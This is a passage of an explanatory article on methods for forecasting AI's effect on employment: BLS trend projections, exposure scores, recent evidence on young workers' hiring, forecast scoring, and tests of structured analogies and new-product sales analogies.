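# Forecasting AI's effect on employment from analogies, base rates and expert judgment

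## What is being forecast, and why past data do not settle it

Forecasts of AI's effect on employment estimate how many people will work, and in which occupations, as employers adopt artificial intelligence. People have long asked this question about machines in general, but it became pressing for AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code, in November 2022. Economists, government statisticians, AI companies and professional forecasters have since published estimates that differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compare two of them in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that unemployment could reach between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years, as AI took over half of the office jobs that people start their careers in. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07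 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade.

Amodei and Acemoglu disagree about AI, but they also forecast different things. Amodei forecasts job losses and Acemoglu forecasts productivity, which does not translate directly into a number of jobs. Much of the public argument mixes measures in the same way, so it helps to start with what each forecast measures.

### Jobs, workers and exposure

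Total employment can mean a count of jobs or a count of people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses both, as it explains in the *Employment Projections* chapter of its Handbook of Methods. Its survey of employers counts jobs and its survey of households counts people, so a nurse with two jobs is counted twice in the first and once in the second.

The labor force consists of everyone who works or is looking for work. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job, and the labor force participation rate is the share of the adult population in the labor force. US participation is now about 62 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used this figure as the starting point for its survey of experts.

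The same job losses can affect the unemployment and participation rates differently. Take 100 adults, of whom 59 work and 3 look for work. Participation is 62 percent and unemployment is 3 in 62, or 4.8 percent. Suppose three of the workers lose their jobs to AI. If all three keep looking for work, unemployment doubles to 9.7 percent and participation stays at 62 percent. If all three stop looking, unemployment rises only to 5.1 percent and participation drops to 59 percent. A forecaster who predicted a jump in unemployment would be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

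Employment in a single occupation can collapse while total employment grows. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), an article in the agency's journal, reports that the number of photographic process workers, who developed film, fell from 86,300 in 2004 to 9,200 in 2023. Total US employment rose by more than 23 million over the same years.

An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that a technology could do or greatly speed up. A widely used set of scores comes from Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who had human experts and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Some tasks qualify only with extra software built around the model, and one version of the score gives those half weight. Under that version, an occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, six directly exposed and eight exposed only with extra software,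 scores (6 + 0.5 × 8) / 20, or 0.5.

That sum does not depend on whether an employer will buy the software, or whether customers will want more of the service once it gets cheaper. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the existing scores and concludes that they measure whether tasks can feasibly be automated but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. In August 2026, BLS published its own exposure ratings, which combine five outside sources into four categories from "low" to "very high". BLS warns in the notes to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages, adoption or worker replacement. The ratings are also relative, so an occupation can stay "moderate" while AI becomes able to do far more of its work, provided exposure rises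 in other occupations too.

### The official trend, and how it allows for AI

Trend extrapolation forecasts a series by extending its past course. The best-known American example is BLS's annual ten-year projection. *Employment Projections* (2026), released on August 27, projects that total employment will grow from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, an increase of 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent over the previous decade. A year earlier, BLS projected growth of 3.1 percent for 2024–34.

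This slowdown appears to come from population projections and past participation trends, not from a forecast of what AI will do. BLS starts from Census Bureau population projections, which include an assumption about migration. For each group by age, sex, race and ethnicity, it smooths the past participation rate *p*, converts it into a logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), fits a straight line through the logits against time, and extends the line to the target year. The conversion keeps projected rates below 100 percent. If a group's participation rose from 90 to 95 percent in one decade, a straight line through the rates themselves would reach 100 percent in the next, while the line through the logits would reach 97.6 percent. BLS then multiplies each projected rate by the group's projected population and adds the results to get the labor force.

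A macroeconomic model then projects output for the whole economy from the labor force, and BLS divides that output among industries. For each industry, an equation relates hours of work to output, to wages relative to prices, and to a time trend that stands in for technological change. Finally, BLS divides each industry's jobs among occupations.

BLS sets its macroeconomic model to reach full employment in the target year, with unemployment at a normal level, so its projections cannot show mass unemployment caused by AI. It also treats the labor force as the main constraint on growth, so projected total employment largely follows population and past participation. Axios noted in *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) that other reports attribute part of the slower job growth to the recent drop in immigration.

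AI enters the projections at the level of industries and occupations. The time trends assume that technology will keep changing at its past pace, and BLS states that its methods are not designed for extremely rapid change. Analysts can also adjust projections by hand. They have used exposure scores to pick occupations for closer study, but they change a projection only when the evidence points clearly one way. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were plainly replacing film, so BLS projected a 23.6 percent decline for photographic process workers before any decline showed in the data. In the 2010s, it judged self-driving trucks too uncertain and did not adjust its projection for truck drivers, whose number grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

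BLS has so far made modest adjustments to its projections for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In the 2023–33 round, it projected 17.9 percent growth for software developers, reasoning that AI makes software cheaper and that cheaper software sells in larger quantities. It projected a 4.4 percent decline for insurance claims adjusters. In the 2025–35 round, it projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, the fastest decline of any major group, while computer and mathematical occupations will grow 7.3 percent. It also expects AI to add jobs in areas such as electricity generation and data processing. Not every projected decline is due to AI. TechInformed, a trade publication, pointed out that BLS attributes the shrinking share of telephone operators to automated phone systems.

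### Why there is no AI trend to extend

Estimating a trend requires a series of observations under roughly stable conditions. For generative AI, there are about four years of data, and those years were unusual because US interest rates rose steeply and then fell, and employers were still reversing their pandemic hiring. Even with a long series, the estimated trend depends on the starting year. Moving a ten-year window forward by one year, from 2014–24 to 2015–25, lowers measured US employment growth from 13.0 to 10.9 percent. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, concluded in June 2026 that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and adoption by firms remains modest.

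The official data also have limits. Lee (2026), in *Position*, lists falling response rates to government surveys, long publication lags, and a lack of important detail on what people do at work. Payroll companies and job sites have faster data, but they collect it for business purposes, and their customers may not represent the whole economy.

AI also keeps changing. Between 2023 and 2024, the best AI score on a standard set of software-engineering problems rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent. All three theoretical sources behind the BLS exposure categories are based on AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier. A statistical relationship between exposure and jobs estimated for the chatbots of 2023 may not hold for their successors, and Lee expects it to shift.

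Nobody can observe the 2026 economy without AI, and more data will not change that. Researchers instead have to compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, or firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, and those groups differ in other ways. Firms adopt AI where they expect it to be profitable. They may also adopt it because workers are scarce, in which case the labor market is driving the adoption.

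### What the record since 2022 shows

The most cited American evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million US workers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and tracks headcount by age.

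Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while separations fell in exposed and unexposed occupations alike. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

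Total employment in the panel grew about 6 percent over the period, and the study finds no sign of economy-wide displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large rise or fall in their employment barely changes the total.

Whether AI caused the gap is in dispute. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, called the AI diagnosis flawed. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other rivals by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, holding one characteristic of the occupations constant at a time. For workers aged 22 to 25 they obtained:

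| Held constant | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, but controlling for education halves it, and with all three controls the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If pandemic schooling or a glut of graduates hurt young degree holders for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller estimate is the better one. But generative AI is good at the written, codified knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, partly because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has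 a college share above 35 percent.

Data from before 2022 also make the trend harder to interpret. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss could be a return to normal, but the other 17 are harder to explain that way.

The size of the gap is also in doubt outside ADP's clients, who are mostly larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, ADP's payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points between the top and bottom fifths, while the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration. Some of the discrepancy may arise because the Census Bureau revised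 its population weights for 2024 to reflect better migration estimates. Counting respondents without weights more than doubles the survey's gap, to 4.7 points.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark in late 2024, received 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces, and linked them to government records of earnings and hours. They then compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after the tools arrived. The estimated differences in earnings and hours were zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects above 2 percent. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but it did not decline more at the workplaces that had adopted AI, which weakens the case that AI caused the decline.

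The Danish comparison is not decisive, though. If firms hold off hiring because they expect AI to improve, or if adopters take business from rivals, workplaces that have not adopted AI are affected too, and the comparison misses that effect. The Danish records also end in December 2024, so they do not cover most of the widening that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report since July 2025.

The newest study, *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Contract terminations also fell, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. Le Monde Informatique, in *IA générative*, put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net, in *Les salariés en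 télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), reported a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations and stressed that jobs suited to remote work are also easier to automate, an overlap that also complicates the American data.

Hiring of young people has weakened in exposed occupations in three countries, with no visible loss in total employment, and the share due to AI is unknown. Extending the trend would not help much. The American gap widened by 4 points in the eleven months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach almost 60 percent by mid-2035. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no such projection, and the data support it no better than a forecast that the gap will level off next year.

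### Substitutes for a trend, and how to score them

Forecasters in this position turn to three other sources. They can draw a historical analogy, basing the forecast on what happened in a past episode that resembles the spread of AI, such as the arrival of electricity or the computer. They can use a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred across a class of similar cases. They can also use structured expert judgment, which means collecting numerical forecasts from chosen people under a fixed procedure designed to limit the errors people make when they guess informally.

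Comparing these methods requires a measure of their accuracy. For a quantity, the usual measure is the percentage error, the difference between forecast and outcome as a share of the outcome. For example, BLS forecast that the number of photographic process workers would fall 23.6 percent from 86,300, which would have left about 65,900 in 2014. The actual number was 28,800, so the forecast was 129 percent too high. BLS correctly predicted a decline but badly underestimated its speed.

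A forecast of a total can have a small percentage error and still be badly wrong about growth. If US employment in 2035 is the same as in 2025, the current BLS projection will be off by only 3.5 percent, even though none of the growth it predicted will have happened.

For events that either happen or do not, forecasters state probabilities, and the standard measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over many questions. Lower is better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a permanent 50 percent always scores 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

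Calibration is a narrower test. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 20 percent happen about 20 percent of the time. Total US employment fell in 4 of the 20 years from 2005 to 2024, so a person who gave a 20 percent chance of a fall every January would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. That person would also have given the same probability in 2009, when employment fell, as in 2015, when it rose. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so a single forecast of employment in 2035 cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

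A forecast's score means little unless it is compared with a simple benchmark, such as "no change", the past trend or an expert's unaided guess. The 2004 BLS projection for photographic process workers was 129 percent too high, but a forecast of no change from 86,300 workers would have been 200 percent too high. BLS removed about a third of that error by accounting for changes already visible in camera shops.

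## Structured analogies: the procedure and its accuracy in tests

Almost any forecast has some historical analogy to support it, and people who find one tend to stop looking. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives an example. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved a new refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials decided that Milford Haven in Wales was the most comparable site and looked no further. Stewart and Leschine objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In February 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

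Green and Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, designed a procedure called structured analogies to make experts consider several cases before anyone drew a conclusion.

### The five steps

An administrator runs the procedure, and a group of experts supplies the cases.

1. The administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target, the situation whose outcome is to be forecast. Neutral experts, or experts with opposing biases, advise on the wording. Where possible the administrator adds a list of possible outcomes.
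2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations. Green and Armstrong suggest at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as they can, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. Each expert lists how every case resembles the target and how it differs, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the possible outcome of the target that comes closest to what happened in that case.
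5. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers by a rule. Green and Armstrong took the case that the expert had rated most similar and used its outcome as the forecast.

Green and Armstrong assumed that experts have useful knowledge but combine it unreliably, so they used a rule that anyone can check to combine it. The experts do not have to forecast anything.

They reproduce one completed questionnaire. It concerns a telecommunications company, "Expander", that turned down an offer to buy the mobile business of a rival, "Localville", and made a hostile bid for the whole company instead. The expert could choose among four outcomes: the bid fails completely, Expander buys only the mobile business, the takeover succeeds at about the offer price of $43 a share, or it succeeds at a substantially higher price. The expert had more than 20 years' experience in conflict management, spent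 an hour on the task and offered three cases:

| Case | Source | Similarities and differences | Rating | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank takeover | Personal experience | Same issue, different industry | 8 | Takeover at about the offer price |
| Merger of government agencies | Personal experience | Also a takeover, but the government ordered it | 4 | Takeover at a substantially higher price |
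| Merger of facilities | Personal and family experience | Combined similar operations | 3 | Purchase of the mobile business only |

The bank takeover has the highest rating, so the forecast is a takeover at about the offer price. The expert's own prediction was the same. Green and Armstrong do not report what happened, but only one of the 12 forecasts they derived from analogies for this conflict was correct, so this one was probably wrong.

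Forecasting employment requires a number rather than a choice from a list. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe an average that gives more weight to more similar cases. If case *i* has similarity rating *s* and outcome *y*, the forecast is the sum of *s* × *y* over all cases, divided by the sum of the ratings. Suppose an expert rates three past technologies 8, 4 and 3, and employment in the affected occupations changed by −30, +10 and 0 percent. The weighted average is (−240 + 40 + 0) / 15, or −13 percent. Taking only the most similar case gives −30 percent, and a plain average gives −7 percent. An administrator who chose among these rules after seeing the expert's answers could pick the one that gave the forecast they preferred, so they should choose the rule beforehand.

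### The test on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on conflicts, which people usually forecast by unaided judgment. They wrote descriptions of eight real disputes, each two pages or less, and disguised any finished dispute whose result participants might otherwise have known. They discarded eight answers because the expert recognized the conflict anyway. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes. Five people who knew the real outcomes rated how well each option matched, and the option with the highest median rating counted as correct.

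Green and Armstrong recruited experts by email, mostly through mailing lists for specialists in conflict or forecasting. Some experts simply picked an outcome, producing 62 unaided forecasts. Others received the analogies questionnaire, but some of them could not think of any cases, and Green and Armstrong counted their 44 forecasts as unaided too. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

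| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom takeover | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
| Athletes' claim to 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
| Investment in new factories | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
| Manufacturer's offer to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
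| Water dispute between two countries | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
| Average of the eight | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) |

Unaided experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than random guesses. Structured analogies were more accurate than the experts in seven of the eight conflicts and cut the share of wrong forecasts from 68 to 54 percent.

Forecasts were right 38 percent of the time when the expert offered one case and 56 percent when the expert offered two or more. First-hand knowledge also seemed to help. Forecasts based on something the expert or someone close to them had lived through were right 49 percent of the time, against 37 percent for those based on cases known from the media, books or other third parties. The most accurate forecasts came from experts who offered at least two cases and knew the most similar one at first hand. These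 23 forecasts were right 60 percent of the time, against 39 percent for the other 72.

Experts with five or more years in conflict management were slightly less accurate than those with fewer, and experts who rated their experience with similar conflicts highly did worse than those who rated it low. If that holds elsewhere, an administrator should choose experts more for the cases they can describe than for their job titles.

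Green and Armstrong also asked the experts for their own predictions after they had listed and rated their cases. These were 42 percent accurate, better than unaided judgment but worse than the rule. In 22 instances, the expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies. Those predictions were right only 25 percent of the time, while the rule applied to the same analogies would have been right 45 percent of the time. The experts were therefore less accurate when they departed from their analogies, though 22 instances is a small sample.

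Green and Armstrong tried four alternative rules that used all 210 analogies, such as picking the outcome that most analogies pointed to or the one with the highest total similarity. All four were 39 or 40 percent accurate, against 46 percent for using only the most similar analogy. Discussing the problem with colleagues did not improve accuracy either (42 percent, against 44 percent for people working alone), and Green and Armstrong recommend that experts work by themselves.

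### How far to trust the 46 percent

The 203 forecasts covered only eight conflicts, and forecasts of the same conflict tend to be right or wrong together. Green and Armstrong therefore used a permutation test to compare the two methods conflict by conflict. If the methods were equally good, each of the eight differences would be equally likely to favor either method, giving 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of signs. The average gain is at least as large as the observed one in 11 of those patterns, and 11/256 is 0.043, which matches the paper's P value of 0.04.

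That calculation counts only patterns that favor analogies. Also counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles the figure to 0.086, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Green and Armstrong did predict the direction of the result in advance, which is the usual defense of a one-tailed test, but the finding is borderline and depends a lot on two conflicts. Without the athletes' claim and the water dispute, the average gain is about 5 percentage points instead of 14. Leaving out only the nurses' dispute, the one conflict in which unaided judgment was more accurate, would raise the average to 18.

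Green and Armstrong also did not assign people to methods at random. At first they sent each version to equal numbers of people on one mailing list, but fewer people completed the longer questionnaires, so most of their later appeals asked for analogies. They argued that random assignment was unnecessary because they wanted experts, not a representative sample. That is a reason to be selective about whom to invite, but people who took the trouble to describe several past disputes may still have been more careful or better informed than people who ticked a box.

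Moving the 44 experts without analogies into the unaided group creates another problem, because anyone who commissions such a forecast will also find that some experts can't think of an analogy, and will have to use their guesses or do without them. If we keep everyone in their original group, the published averages imply that people who received the analogies questionnaire were right about 42 percent of the time, and those who received the plain one about 31 percent. These figures are approximate because the published averages give each conflict equal weight. The advantage shrinks from 14 points to about 12, but nearly a third of the responses to the analogies questionnaire contained no analogy.

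The 56 and 60 percent figures are harder to interpret. An expert who can name two similar disputes may understand that type of dispute better, and might have forecast well without the procedure. The more senior experts did poorly, which is slight evidence against this explanation. The 60 percent figure also comes from 23 forecasts, about three per conflict, so its margin of error is roughly 20 points either way even if we treat the forecasts as independent.

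Finally, the people who tested the method also invented it and have kept promoting it. Armstrong and Green's 2018 checklist of forecasting methods reports that structured analogies reduced error by an average of 40 percent, based on ten comparisons in three studies. Their original experiment found a 21 percent reduction overall.

### Later tests of a simpler version

Most of the later tests come from Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and his co-authors. They used "semi-structured analogies", in which experts recall and rate cases as before but then make the final forecast themselves. This saves the administrator work but removes the rule, which was more accurate than the experts' own conclusions in the conflict experiment.

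For *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government programs in a European Union country. One program gave undergraduates up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety and paid for a short broadband subscription. Twenty experts used unaided judgment and 20 used semi-structured analogies. Ten joined a Delphi panel, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The other five met over dinner, recalled and rated analogies, and agreed on a joint forecast. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value.

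| Question (actual result) | Unaided judgment | Semi-structured analogies | Delphi | Discussion group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who bought a laptop (87.0%) | 11.6 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Weeks until half the students had joined (3.5) | 214.3 | 145.7 | 111.4 | 71.4 |
| Parents who received training (52.2%) | 46.9 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 5.4 |
| Parents who earned a certificate (31.3%) | 56.2 | 44.1 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
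| Parents who took up broadband (15.0%) | 146.0 | 190.7 | 166.7 | 100.3 |
| Average | 95.0 | 87.0 | 69.4 | 43.3 |

Compared with unaided judgment, the average error was 8.4 percent lower with analogies, 27 percent lower with Delphi and 54.4 percent lower in the discussion group.

The 8.4 percent comes entirely from the question about weeks. Analogies did worse on the other four questions, with an average error of 72 percent against 65 percent for unaided judgment. On the question about weeks, the gain came from the less expert participants. Among unaided forecasters, the 11 with less expertise missed by 12 weeks on average and the nine with more expertise by less than two. In the analogies group, both the more and the less expert missed by about five weeks. Perhaps recalling a past program keeps novices from guessing wildly but makes specialists less accurate, though one question is not enough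 to establish that.

The test was also a weak trial of analogies because the experts produced so few, about one case per program on average. In the conflict experiment, the gains came mainly from people who had two or more. Analogies also did not make people more realistic about their uncertainty. Nikolopoulos and colleagues asked for ranges that would contain the true answer 90 percent of the time, but the unaided group's ranges contained it 38 percent of the time and the analogies group's 36 percent.

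The 54.4 percent figure for the discussion group comes from an uneven comparison. The error for unaided judgment is the average of 20 people's separate errors, while the group's is the error of one agreed forecast. Combining forecasts cancels out errors in opposite directions. If one person forecasts 80 percent and another 94 percent when the answer is 87, each is off by 7 points but their average is exactly right. Averaging the unaided forecasts would therefore have produced some of the group's advantage. All five group members also had high expertise, compared with nine of the 20 unaided forecasters, and there was only one such group.

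The Delphi result should be discounted similarly. In the first round, before receiving any feedback, the ten panelists were using unaided judgment, yet they beat the unaided group on four of the five questions. They seem to have been better forecasters to begin with.

*Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (Litsiou, Polychronakis and colleagues, 2022) compared unaided judgment, semi-structured analogies and discussion groups on a disguised European space mission. The forecasters were business master's students, most with three to five years' work experience. Everyone answered two of the three questions correctly, so the methods differed only on the third, the share of its objectives the mission would achieve, with five bands of 20 points each to choose from. The correct band was 61–80 percent. The students chose it 22.64 percent of the time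 unaided, 27.27 percent with analogies and 57.14 percent in groups. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

These percentages correspond to very small counts. The first two fit 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the rate rose only because fewer people answered. The third fits four groups out of seven. The same students used all three methods over about a week, so they had more time to think about the mission before each new method, and the groups met with laptops and an internet connection. Litsiou and colleagues conclude that semi-structured analogies improve accuracy, but their data are just as consistent with no effect.

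*Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) provides less direct evidence on analogies. The researchers ran a nine-month forecasting tournament with 314 registered participants, of whom 195 stayed fully engaged. They gave some participants 20 extra minutes of training in structured methods such as forecasting by analogy. They report preliminary evidence that the training increased the number of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, but caution that trained participants may not have used the methods.

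In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the written explanations of 55,463 forecasts for 60 patterns of reasoning. The forecasts came from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, and the forecasters followed no prescribed procedure. Analogies belong to a family of patterns that the researchers call analytical, and no pattern in that family was associated with lower accuracy. This suggests that using an analogy does not generally harm a forecast, though better forecasters may simply write better explanations. The result is only weak evidence about structured analogies, because these forecasters did not rate similarities or apply a rule.

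The application of structured analogies closest to employment has no accuracy figures. *Long-Term Economic Forecasting with Structured Analogies and Interaction Groups* (Alghassab, Nikolopoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes a study design in which participants would name the best sectors for Saudi Arabia to invest in as it reduces its dependence on oil, and then recall countries that had followed a similar path. Its stated aim was to show the methods' potential, and the outcomes needed to check the forecasts are decades away.

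An independent replication of the conflict experiment would be more useful than any of these, but there does not seem to be one. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists several dozen works that cite *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. Judging by their titles, those published since 2022 cover other topics, such as corporate sales growth and demand for rarely ordered stock.

### Sales of new products

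Companies have reason to forecast sales by analogy when a product is new and has no sales history. Researchers can test the method on dozens of such products and measure the outcomes in units sold, which makes these tests more relevant to employment than the conflict experiment.

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, used American sales records for 23 older products, including camcorders, fax machines and cordless phones, to forecast sales of 21 newer ones, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. They relied on the Bass model, a standard description of how a product spreads. If *m* is the number of people who will ever buy it and *Y* the number who have already done so, then

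new buyers this year = (*p* + *q* × *Y* / *m*) × (*m* − *Y*).

The parameter *p* reflects purchases people make on their own initiative, and *q* reflects purchases they make because others have bought. With *p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.4 and a market of 100 million, 2 million people buy in the first year and about 2.7 million in the second, and sales peak after roughly seven years. If *q* is 0.8, sales peak after four and a half years. Goodwin and colleagues took *p* and *q* from older products, which they chose in several ways, and applied them to newer ones. The error is the average amount by which a forecast missed a year's sales, as a percentage of the product's average annual sales.

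| Where *p* and *q* came from | Average error (%) |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known afterwards | 13.7 |
| The best single analogy, picked with hindsight | 30.1 |
| Average of all 23 older products | 53.3 |
| Average of the five most similar | 53.4 |
| Regression on product characteristics | 53.8 |
| Weighted average of the three most similar | 59.4 |
| The most similar product | 64.9 |
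| One older product picked at random | 69.3 |
| Averages from two published lists of products | 69.0 and 103.1 |

A forecast that is off by half is poor, although Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1967 survey of 16 firms whose forecasts for new consumer products were off by 49 percent. The comparison within the table matters more than the size of the errors. Goodwin and colleagues measured similarity on 13 characteristics, such as whether a product was portable and how many days an average earner had to work to afford it, but forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly more accurate than those based on one picked at random. A good analogy usually existed, as the 30.1 percent shows, but the similarity measure could not identify it in advance. Averaging several products improved accuracy however they were chosen, and most of the benefit came from the first five or six.

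This contradicts the conflict experiment, where the most similar case did better than any way of combining cases. The type of outcome may explain the difference, because averaging numbers cancels out errors in opposite directions and voting among categories does not. The conflict experiment also relied on people who often knew the case personally to judge similarity, while the sales test used a formula. Employment change is a number, which favors averaging several cases. But a forecaster who knows a past automation well might see a resemblance that a list of characteristics misses.

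People who choose analogies from memory may pick cases because they are recent or easy to recall. Goodwin and colleagues cite *Providing support for the use of analogies in demand forecasting tasks* (Lee, Goodwin and colleagues, 2007) on this problem.

The older products also biased the forecasts toward slower adoption. The value of *q* was on average 0.485 higher for products launched after 1995, even after allowing for the newer products' shorter sales histories, which tend to inflate *q*. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, and they mention other work that points to rapidly falling prices. Nobody in 1995 could have known that new products would spread faster, so the forecasts could not take this into account.

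### What carries over to AI and jobs

These results support asking several people for several cases each, and give some support for combining the answers with a fixed rule. They are much weaker evidence of how accurate a forecast of AI's effect on employment would be.

One reason is that the conflict experiment did not test forecasts of timing. It offered a short list of possible decisions without specifying when they would happen. For employment, the speed matters as much as the direction. Retirements can account for most of the decline if an occupation halves over 30 years, but not if it halves in five. An administrator could write options with dates, such as "employment falls by more than 20 percent by 2035", but nobody has tested structured analogies on questions of that kind. The nearest evidence is the laptop program, where forecasters had to estimate how many weeks the program would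 take to reach half the students, and every method did badly.

The condition behind the best results, first-hand knowledge of the analogy, is also hard to meet. Nobody forecasting today worked in a factory while it was switching from steam to electric power, so all knowledge of that case is second-hand, the type that gave 37 percent accuracy in the conflict experiment. Many people have first-hand knowledge of more recent changes, such as bank managers who installed cash machines or typists who switched to word processors. An administrator applying the experiment's findings would recruit them alongside economists and historians. But they know best what happened in one workplace or occupation, which may tell them little about total employment.

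Disguising the target is probably impossible too. Green and Armstrong disguised past conflicts so that the experts would be less likely to know the outcomes, which isn't a concern when forecasting the future. But a disguise can also limit bias, and Alghassab and colleagues planned to withhold Saudi Arabia's name at first for that reason. Experts would recognize AI from a description of a technology that writes text and code and is spreading through offices, and most experts on the subject already have an opinion about its effect on jobs. The rule stops them from overriding their analogies at the end, but they can still choose analogies that support their opinion. For example, they can list occupations that disappeared if they expect mass unemployment, or occupations that grew if they don't.

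Asking more experts may not fix this. In the conflict experiment, many cases came from the experts' own lives, so each additional person was likely to bring something new. Experts on technology and work have mostly read the same books and would probably offer the same few famous cases, such as electricity, so their answers would not be independent evidence.

In the sales test, Goodwin and colleagues assumed that *m*, the eventual size of the market, was already known, and used analogies only to forecast how fast each product would spread. This gave the forecasts a large advantage, but they were still off by about half. For AI, the equivalent of *m* is how much work it will eventually be able to do and how much of that work employers will hand over, which is the main thing people disagree about. The error from the change in *q* could also recur. If AI spreads through workplaces faster than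 computers did, an analogy with computers will forecast its effects later than they occur, even if the two technologies are otherwise similar.

The form of structured analogies that Green and Armstrong recommend also does not produce a probability. One of their alternative rules comes close, because it divides an expert's analogies among the outcomes in proportion to their similarity ratings. In the telecom questionnaire, this gives 8/15, or 53 percent, to a takeover at about the offer price, 27 percent to a takeover at a higher price and 20 percent to the purchase of the mobile business. It gives zero to the complete failure of the bid, because none of the expert's three cases ended that way. For employment, the same arithmetic would give zero to any outcome that has never happened before, including the lasting mass unemployment that some people fear from AI. An administrator who wants to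 allow for that outcome has to add a probability separately, and the analogies provide no basis for choosing its size.

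## Reference classes: forecasting from base rates

Three or four analogies are too few to give the probability of an outcome, so reference class forecasting uses many more cases. The forecaster picks a set of past cases similar to the one being forecast, counts how often each outcome occurred, and uses that frequency, the base rate, as the starting point for the forecast.

### The outside view

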